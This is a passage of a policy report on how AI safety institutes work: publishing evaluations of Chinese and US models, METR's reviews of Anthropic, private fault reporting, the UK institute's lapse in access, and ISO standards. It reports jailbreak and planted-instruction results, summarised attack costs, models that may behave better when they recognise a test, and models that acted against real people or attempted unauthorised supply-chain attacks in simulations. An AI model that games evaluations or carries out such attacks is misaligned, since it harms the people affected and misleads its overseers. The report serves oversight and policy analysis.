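The US institute published joint pre-release tests of American models in 2024. NIST's list of the institute's publications shows a shift since 2025 to evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. This reflects President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI, as the institute was then called, to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models.

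In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

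These results satisfy most of the premises. They are specific, they compare named products, and the hijacking result concerns a fault that would hurt the customer. A software company choosing a model could use that result immediately. Customers have less reason to care about the result on malicious requests, because the victims would mostly be other people.

It is unknown whether customers reacted to the evaluation. NIST noted that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but this growth came before the evaluation. A fair test would compare later downloads with downloads of similar models that CAISI had not criticised.

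The political framing makes the evidence less convincing to foreign readers. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may still be right, and American models went through the same tests. But the US government has a commercial interest in the results, so a Kenyan or Indian official has to ask how it chose which comparisons to make. Outsiders also cannot repeat some of the tests, because they are private.

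Different measures can also confuse readers. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag in overall ability, while AISI put the same model about five months behind on its short cyber tasks. Both can be correct, since the first figure combines many abilities and the second covers only hacking, but a minister who sees both in the press may conclude that the experts disagree.

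The two institutes avoided this problem with Kimi K3 by testing it together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. In tests on 41 real flaws in software used by the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

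The timing matters because nobody can recall a model's weights after release. A finding published beforehand could at least inform the decision to release them, although there is no public sign that it changed Moonshot AI's plans.

In August the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety evaluation with outside security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published the model's scores on ExploitBench, the test of browser flaws that the institutes had used on Kimi K3. Since both steps came after the institutes' public testing, that testing may have changed what Z.ai felt it should do. But ExploitBench is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, and the industry was already arguing about the danger of open models, so the timing is only weak evidence of the institutes' influence.

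### Secrecy and tests that models can recognise

Institutes depend on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models, so they have a reason to agree to confidentiality and limit their public criticism. Customers and legislators then learn less about the models.

Publication can also inform attackers. AISI reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, that repeating the request got past these refusals, and that one long attack run cost an estimated $1.19, against about $85 for a leading closed model. Defenders need this information, but criminals can use it too. The harm from publishing it is probably small, because anyone can download the model and find out for a few dollars. A detailed account of which steps a model can help with in making a pathogen would be more dangerous, since few readers could find that out as easily on their own.

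When to publish also depends on whether anyone can still fix the fault. An institute can tell the developer of a closed model first and publish after the repair. Copies of an open model are already in circulation, so delay protects fewer people and leaves defenders unaware of the fault.

Test results can also mislead because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean published result overstates its safety. A result can also understate a model's safety. AISI could not establish how far the agents in its August incident believed they were in a fictional exercise, and an agent that knew the people were real might have behaved better.

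Published proof that a model can do something is more reliable than published evidence that it behaves well, because the good behaviour may not last outside the test. An institute that publishes reassuring results about behaviour should state how it checked for test awareness, or readers will trust the results too much.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a private non-profit that evaluates AI models, has no legal powers or government backing, yet it has published criticism of a frontier developer. In August 2026 Anthropic issued a report arguing that the catastrophic risk from its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the part about models acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable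 enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No one who had read only the public version could have reached that conclusion, so in this case confidential access made the public criticism better informed.

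Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. That is to the company's credit, but reviewers who know about a veto may soften a draft before anyone asks them to.

Anthropic announced different terms on 15 October 2026, after it had engaged METR, which wrote that review. The journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that six METR staff had received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It added that the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

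More access also brought more secrecy. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. Readers learned METR's conclusions but could check less of the reasoning behind them.

METR partly addressed this by keeping the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A government institute could easily do the same by stating in each publication what kinds of material it had left out, who had asked for this, and whether the conclusion depended on the omitted material.

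METR's work has had some visible effects. In May, after reviewing an earlier risk report, METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed. It is easier to get a company to revise a document than to change a model. ABC News covered the November assessment in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR has also persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a single risk assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, whose results come closer to being as comparable as the Los Angeles grades.

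All of this depended on companies inviting METR in. METR's work shows that an organisation without legal powers can publish serious criticism if the developer agrees to the terms in advance, but a developer with something to hide can decline.

### What a small institute can publish

An institute with no special access can test open-weight models and any model on public sale. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a series of offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks and found that the model refused none of them. Lyptus Research put the data from its cyber study online for anyone to check.

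Computing costs need not be an obstacle. At the prices AISI quotes, ten long attack runs on each of three models, one closed and two open, would cost about $1,300. Even the small budget of India's "Safe & Trusted AI" programme could cover that many times over. Employing people who can build a realistic network and interpret the results costs more, which is a reason for small institutes to borrow a network.

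A small institute testing as an ordinary customer would also see less than AISI does. Developers let AISI switch off the misuse filters on their closed models to measure the models' full abilities, but the small institute could test only the filtered version that the public gets, which is the right test for some questions. It should ask permission first, because developers may suspend accounts that appear to belong to attackers.

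An Indian institute could look for problems that larger institutes have missed by sending the same harmful requests in English, Hindi and Tamil to the models that Indian companies use. If a model complied with 8% of the requests in English, the rate CAISI found for American models, about 260 requests in each language would give the institute an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 16% in Tamil. Singapore's institute has already led joint tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages.

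Such a study would satisfy all four premises if it named the models and appeared when buyers were choosing between them. It would mainly help against everyday harms, since a customer who switches models does not stop an attacker from using the old one. A weakness that appears only in Tamil matters for catastrophic risk because an attacker anywhere can translate a request into Tamil. For that risk, the most important readers are therefore the developer's engineers and the governments that can press them to fix the weakness.

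## Reporting faults to developers before release

An institute can test a model before release and tell the developer's engineers directly, in private, what went wrong. The argument is that a developer will usually fix a fault that a trusted tester reports in confidence. The company learns of the fault while it is still cheap to repair, rivals and journalists do not hear of it, and the fix may prevent a later scandal or lawsuit. AISI states in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that one of its purposes is to help developers strengthen their systems.

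Unlike publication, private reporting takes a finding straight to people who can change the model, and they need little persuading to make an easy fix. But it works only if the company gives the institute access to the model, the institute finds faults that the company's own staff missed, and the company chooses to fix them. The evidence on finding and fixing faults is fairly good, but access broke down for a time in autumn 2026.

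### How a voluntary test works

A test starts with an agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding that either side can leave. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements with the US institute in 2024. By then Anthropic had let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

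The developer then decides how much to show. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what it gave the British testers: unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. Anthropic also gave testers a record of known weaknesses so they could look for others, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

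Testing runs in rounds. Starting in May 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested them again. The teams met about once a week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic kept in daily contact with its testers at critical times. Both companies found that this long collaboration uncovered more than a single test just before launch would have.

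The institute reports each fault to the developer, which ranks it by seriousness and decides what to do. The developer may change the product, retrain a filter, enforce its rules more strictly or do nothing. The institute can test a repair before release only if the developer continues to give it access.

### What the testers found

Official reports give rough counts. Beaumont (2025), writing as AISI's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, reported that the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had revealed "dozens" of vulnerabilities. OpenAI said its share was more than a dozen detailed reports. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), referred in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to parliament, to "a large number" that developers had addressed before release. None of the three stated how many faults the developers did not fix. Beaumont also cited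 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise on AI agents with the company Grey Swan, so the totals depend on what testers count as one fault.

Many of the faults were weaknesses in the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. Others were mistakes in a product's setup that let harmful material pass unchecked. CAISI also found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

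That repair is good evidence for private reporting but weaker evidence for testing before release. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but attacked the version already on sale.

Of the changes on record, Anthropic's took the most work. After government testers found one serious weakness in its safeguards, the company restructured them to address the whole class of problem instead of patching only that weakness. It cited the finding as the reason.

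Both companies published their accounts on the same day in September 2025, and both had an interest in presenting the partnership favorably. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed the improvements two weeks later, but it mostly referred readers to the companies' posts. Still, the companies described specific faults and repairs, and the institutes could have contradicted them.

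It is harder to tell whether the developers would have found the same faults on their own. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and Anthropic pays members of the public to report weaknesses. But OpenAI called the two ChatGPT Agent flaws "novel", and CAISI needed experts in both conventional hacking and AI to exploit them. OpenAI also said that some of AISI's findings would have been much harder to reach without its special access. Fixing faults that few attackers could have found reduces risk by less than the number of fixes would imply.

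Safeguards have improved. In its trends report, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that getting round the later one's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort for some kinds of request. It also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Repairs have therefore made attacks slower and harder but not impossible, and the institutes deserve only part of the credit.

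The companies documented repairs that let a launch go ahead, but neither described delaying or cancelling a release because of an institute's finding. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that the findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", and a documented delay would be the best evidence for that.

Faults in how a model tends to behave are also harder to repair than gaps in a filter. After the August 2026 report that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a test, Anthropic and AISI both studied what went wrong and agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have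 recognised that they were in a test. If the second explanation is right, they may still have the fault.

### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US institute, CAISI, extended voluntary testing to three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover evaluation before release, further tests afterwards and joint research. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from across government taking part.

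CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Including those two, five companies had agreements with CAISI.

According to the announcement, the agreements are expected to lead to "voluntary product improvements", and it mentions no duty to fix anything. But companies had reasons to cooperate besides the value of the tests. The day before the announcement, reports emerged that the administration was considering requiring government clearance of new models. Those reports did not cause the agreements, which must have taken longer than a day to negotiate, but the companies may well have known already that policy was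 moving towards such a requirement.

Britain's AISI also had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the July 2026 annual report of the country's science department (DSIT 2026). Seven weeks after the report, one of those developers released a model without showing it to AISI.

### The British institute loses access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Only American organisations had vetted it, and Anthropic had bypassed the British institute for the first time, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), which drew on Financial Times reporting. Anthropic intended the model for cybersecurity and life sciences and offered it only to approved organisations in the United States. It had looser safeguards than a public model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK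 safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), so the few people who could use it could do more with it.

Anthropic gave no reason for leaving AISI out. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the decision followed AISI's findings about Mythos 5, though the company had not linked the two. Retaliation is possible but not very likely, since Anthropic had cited the incident as a reason for improving its security the day before the launch.

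Politico offered a better explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

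The request fitted a wider pattern of American restrictions. In June the US temporarily barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and by July the White House was dictating which companies could have new ones, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. But AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out, so either American reviewers had already finished with Astra or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

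| Model | Developer | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September, to approved US organisations | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | AISI tested it in the week of release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Unconfirmed |

Of these models, only Mythos 5.1 certainly came out without a British test, though American testers had examined it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the launches of 22 September as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Kelly relied on Politico's report and had received no answers from either company.

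British officials responded without criticising Anthropic. Henry de Zoete, who had become AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the company's model, and the Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". AISI continued to publish awkward results. On 28 September, with the American request still in force, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

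The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, as did The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) the next day. Narayan confirmed the reversal in a speech in London on 12 October, saying Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access.

### Consent from two parties

AISI needed consent from Anthropic and, in practice, from the US government to test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's earlier promises were not enough, because they could not bind the US government. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the episode raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. The US institute does not face this problem with American developers, since the second consent comes from its own government.

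The need for government consent also makes access less reliable than the number of separate agreements suggests. If two developers each withheld one model in ten for unrelated reasons, the institute would miss both only 1% of the time when both had a new model ready. But a single request from the White House can block access to both at once, and signing up a third American developer would not help. A British legal right of access would bind the companies but could subject them to conflicting demands from two governments.

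The voluntary system restored AISI's access without any law. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counted 17 days until access returned, but concluded that AISI can no longer take it for granted. That count runs from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, and the gap was 40 days counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The 17-day figure is also a poor measure of what AISI missed, because every model in the table had come out before those days began, and restoring access after a launch cannot provide a test before it.

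The lesson for other institutes depends on why access returned. British diplomacy is one explanation. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together. Both accounts make the British side look good, but they are consistent with the timing.

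American policy was also changing. On 9 October, two days before the reported reversal, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. An administration growing more worried about AI had less reason to shut out an ally's testers. It may also have wanted their help, since the two institutes had jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

The restriction might also have been temporary from the start. The White House had asked only to go first, so the companies could have shared the models once American reviewers had finished. But the Telegraph described a change of decision, which suggests that the restriction did not simply lapse when the American review ended.

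Diplomacy and the shift in American policy together seem the most likely explanation for AISI regaining access, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. The developers' role is unclear because both declined to comment when the request became public. If diplomacy mattered, AISI regained access partly because Britain is a close ally and has the best-funded government testing body. Voluntary access can evidently survive one serious shock under those conditions. Narayan, when asked whether the arrangement would last, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

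### Private reporting by smaller institutes

Kenya, Singapore and India have less to offer a developer than Britain does, and less influence in Washington if they can't get access. Japan and South Korea have better prospects because they are close American allies with their own technical agencies, but they would need the same two consents.

Cost is another obstacle. In July 2026 AISI warned that tests with small computing budgets can understate a model's abilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A small institute that gained early access to a model but ran a cheap test might wrongly reassure its ministers.

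Such an institute could instead privately report faults in products already on sale. The ChatGPT Agent case shows that a developer can repair a released product within a day, because it runs the model on its own computers and can update it for everyone at once. For example, an Indian institute could examine an AI agent that Indian banks use and send the developer its findings. It would need no special access, and a foreign government could interfere only by cutting off ordinary customers as well. This would not work for open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall.

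The institute could also give the developer a deadline for repairing the fault. Security researchers often report a software flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, which gives the company time to repair it and a reason not to delay. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have studied how far this practice could apply to AI safeguards. A small institute has no early access to lose, so a developer would have more reason to believe it will publish. If a fault could help someone make a weapon, the institute should send the details to other governments and say publicly only that the fault exists and remains unrepaired.

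## Shaping international standards

Institutes can help write technical standards, which are written agreements on how to do something, such as run and document a safety test. A standard may change testing at many companies, including those that would never give an institute early access to their models. By reporting a fault privately, an institute can expect to get at most one model fixed. Institutes need no legal powers to contribute to standards, and in the main international committee Singapore's vote counts as much as America's. This work can reduce catastrophic risk only if the standards include the institutes' methods and cover dangers large enough to matter, and if developers follow them.

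Two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), jointly run the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), says SC 42 first met in April 2018 and works on AI terminology, data, trustworthiness and testing, among other subjects. Each country takes part through one national standards body, such as BSI in Britain. A safety institute can therefore only advise its national body or ask it to nominate one of the institute's staff as an expert, as Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*.

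### From proposal to publication

A country proposes a standard by submitting a form with at least an outline of the text. The project then passes through several stages, which ISO sets out in its voting rules.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to pass | Usual voting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on starting the project | A simple majority, with at least five members nominating experts | 12 weeks |
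| Drafting | A working group of experts writes the text | Agreement among the experts | No vote |
| Committee | Participating members comment and vote | Consensus in the committee | 8 weeks, sometimes skipped |
| Enquiry | All full ISO members can vote | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks, after 8 for translation |
| Approval | ISO members vote yes or no on the final text | The same as at enquiry | 8 weeks, usually skipped |

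The whole process takes up to 36 months, or about nine on the shortest path, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a Norwegian training course from Standard Norge. Drafting takes most of that time. A convenor runs the working group, and each project has an editor who writes the text and works through the comments. The experts are supposed to act as independent specialists, not national delegates.

SC 42 can also publish a technical specification, a lighter type of document for subjects that are still changing. It needs the committee's approval but not an enquiry vote among all ISO members. Most recent work on testing AI takes this form.

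### Where a small country has influence

*SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (Diab, 2024) lists 37 participating and 23 observing countries in October 2023, a third of them developing countries. By August 2024, Fort counted 39 and 26. If only those 39 participating countries voted on a draft standard and none abstained, ten votes against would defeat it, whichever countries cast them.

Writing a standard probably matters more than voting on it, because other countries mostly react to the editor's draft. A country with a finished draft can also save time, since the proposer can ask on ISO's proposal form for an attached draft to start at the committee or enquiry stage. Few countries have drafts on testing advanced models, so an institute that runs such tests every month can offer something most countries can't.

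India has shown that a country can advance a proposed international AI standard without the support of the largest powers. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that the committee sent six new proposals to a vote in October 2024. All six nominated editors came from Asia, three of them from India. The United States objected to all three Indian proposals and the United Kingdom to two, but the votes went ahead. Australia and Germany also objected to one of the three, on the quality of generative AI's output. That proposal was a registered project by February 2026, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 25590*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS.

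Small countries also hold posts in SC 42. At the same meeting, SC 42 appointed Irish convenors for 2025 to 2027 to two of the five working groups it does not share with other committees. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) named a Ugandan expert, Barbara Ritah Atim, as editor of a report on how people and AI systems work in teams. A South African was co-convenor of the joint group on language. Kenya could realistically aim for a similar role.

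However, an editor has to record what the group agrees and cannot insert a national position. According to ISO, the United States also provides SC 42's secretariat and, until the end of 2027, its chair. A small country can therefore lead a narrow project much more easily than it can redirect the committee's programme.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Nobody has to follow an ISO standard unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Several mechanisms can add that requirement later.

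Trade law gives international standards some legal force. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base technical regulations on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly finished. They can depart from the standard if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. In 2002, Peru won a case under this rule against a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, although an international food standard allowed the name for others. The rule covers goods, so it is uncertain how far it applies to AI models sold as online services.

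This rule can also weaken protection. If SC 42 adopted a weak standard, a foreign government could cite it against a country that wanted stricter tests. The US institute already has instructions to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation, and American negotiators could use a weak international standard to argue against such regulation.

The European Union gives standards legal effect more directly. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write "harmonised standards" for a particular law. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but must then show for itself that it complies.

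The European bodies sometimes adopt ISO text. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059 rev* lists a 2024 European edition of ISO/IEC 25059, which describes how to specify and measure the quality of AI systems. The ISO standard's editor in 2020 was Adam Leon Smith, a British expert, so a text he had edited entered the European system four years after Britain left the EU. The European edition creates the legal presumption only if the Commission also lists it.

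Contracts can make a standard binding even when no law requires it. A bank might require its suppliers to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its use of AI. Singapore has a national accreditation programme for that standard, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release by the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG. Contracts helped NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework spread widely, but customers mostly ask for protection against harms to themselves.

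Insurers could offer cheaper cover to companies that follow a standard. They set such discounts most confidently for risks with a long record of claims, such as fire. AI-assisted biological attacks have no record of claims, so an insurer would struggle to work out how large a discount a safety test justifies.

### References to standards in AI laws

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the summary in CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The state's technology department must also advise legislators each year on updating the law's definitions. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic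 Risk* (2025) notes that this advice must reflect "widely accepted" standards, so a standard could eventually influence which companies the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It imposes almost the same duty, but developers must describe "in detail" how they handle standards. Neither law requires developers to adopt any particular standard, and a company could probably comply by explaining why it had adopted very few.

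A voluntary standard can become enforceable once a company writes it into its framework. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. These penalties also give cautious legal departments a reason to limit what the framework promises.

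Government guidance can also gain legal force under the New York law. The state office that administers the law may designate a US federal guidance document on reporting serious incidents if the document is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rules. A developer that chooses to follow the document then breaks state law if it fails to meet it. Guidance from the US institute could qualify, but guidance from the British or Indian institute could not.

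The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly substitutes for standards that do not yet exist. Under the AI Act, developers of the riskiest models can use the code to show that they meet their duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. The code commits its signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and an institute's published testing methods could help show what is state of the art. The eventual standard may matter more, because developers who follow it would be legally presumed to meet the duties it covers.

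### Three models of cooperation

Fort's paper proposed three ways for institutes to work on standards and rated each for how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely countries would accept it, and how much technical expertise it would have.

| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
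| United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

Under the Seoul model, institutes from ten aligned countries and the EU would agree on standards through the Network and could later submit them to SC 42. Fort expected this small group to move quickly, but noted that most institutes would need wider mandates and more staff, and that China might reject the results. The Network has since taken a modest step in this direction by issuing a best-practice document.

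Negotiations with China would aim for basic standards that both sides could trust. Fort saw American suspicion of Chinese motives as the main obstacle. The two countries do cooperate within SC 42, but on subjects far less sensitive than how to respond when a frontier model escapes control. In April 2024 the committee agreed without objection to vote on a proposal, with one Chinese and one American editor, for measuring how well AI performs common tasks such as classification.

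In the SC 42 model, institutes would advise their national standards bodies. Fort rated the committee's expertise as low because these bodies are generalists that rely on people in their own countries for knowledge of AI. India belongs neither to the Seoul group as Fort defined it nor to the Network, so SC 42 is the only one of these forums where it would have its own vote.

Fort thought that the models could work together. Judging by the ratings, institutes could do this by developing a method in the small group, where they have expertise and can move quickly, and then taking it to SC 42 for wider acceptance.

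### Who influenced SC 42 from 2024 to 2026

The committee's records show that middle powers have been very active. The table gives examples of countries proposing a project or supplying its editor.

| Country | Subject and number | Role | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Overview of AI testing (42119-2) | Proposer and co-editor | Published November 2025 |
| South Korea | Red teaming (42119-7) | Proposer and editor | Due December 2027 |
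| Singapore | Testing generative AI (42119-8) | Proposer | In drafting, mid-2026 |
| India | Quality of generative AI output (25590) | Editor nominated in 2024 | Registered, February 2026 |
| Japan | Human oversight of AI (42105) | Editor | In development, October 2024 |
| Canada | Revised quality models for AI (25059) | Editor | Planned for September 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Logging of events in AI systems (24970) | Editor | In development, October 2024 |

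South Korea has the strongest finished example of shaping a standard. ETRI, the state electronics research institute that houses the country's safety institute, spent more than five years on a specification that gives an overview of AI testing. It adapts existing software testing methods to AI and covers the quality of training data, bias, inputs designed to deceive a model, and the drop in performance that can follow when real-world data change. Later documents on red teaming and generative AI build on the specification, which gives Korea some influence over projects that other countries lead.

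The safety institute opened only in November 2024, after this work had started. ETRI's standards researchers did the work, partly through projects on medical devices. Their co-editor, Stuart Reid, was technical director of STA Testing Consulting, a company that ETRI calls one of its startups and that could benefit from demand for testing. He was also a convenor of the joint working group and represented the British standards body there, so the project was less purely Korean than ETRI's announcement suggests.

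The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* reports that ETRI is also editing the specification on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the specification will cover how to choose risks and attack methods, run the tests and report the findings. Safety institutes routinely do similar work.

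No safety institute is listed as the proposer or editor of any of these projects. ISO's list of organisations with formal links to SC 42 includes the OECD, Consumers International and MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, but not the Network or any national safety institute. The European Commission, which contains the EU AI Office, does have such a link.

Middle powers have influence in SC 42, but most of it would probably exist without safety institutes. Indian experts, for example, were winning editorships when their government had not yet formally established its institute. An Indian institute could start by advising those experts, who already have seats and know the procedures.

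### Singapore's proposal on generative AI

The best evidence that the institutes' work has reached an international standard comes from Singapore's proposal for one. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page inviting British comments, reproduces the reasoning. The proposal argued that methods for testing chatbots and similar systems were fragmented and that model developers were asking for a common approach. It cited the Network's joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025, the red-teaming guide from Japan's safety institute, and two free testing tools, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect.

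The members' vote on whether to start the project closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. Work began on 12 September in a joint group with ISO's software engineering committee, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* from DIN, the German standards body. When SC 42 met in Singapore in April 2026, the government announced that it had "put forward" the standard. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a new project with a working group draft. A 36-month timetable from the start of work would end in September 2028.

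The proposal cites the institutes' methods to support its case. But IMDA, Singapore's lead agency for digital policy, traces the proposal to its own testing tools and mentions the country's safety institute only as part of a wider commitment. The institutes probably did contribute, but indirectly.

The planned content is also modest. The specification will describe what a good test should cover but leave out figures such as a minimum number of prompts. It deals only with attacks made through prompts. The proposal lists false answers, toxic content and misinformation as new risks, alongside the older problems of bias and data leaks. A company could carefully follow a specification with this scope and still not test whether its model helps with biological weapons.

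### Inspect as a common tool

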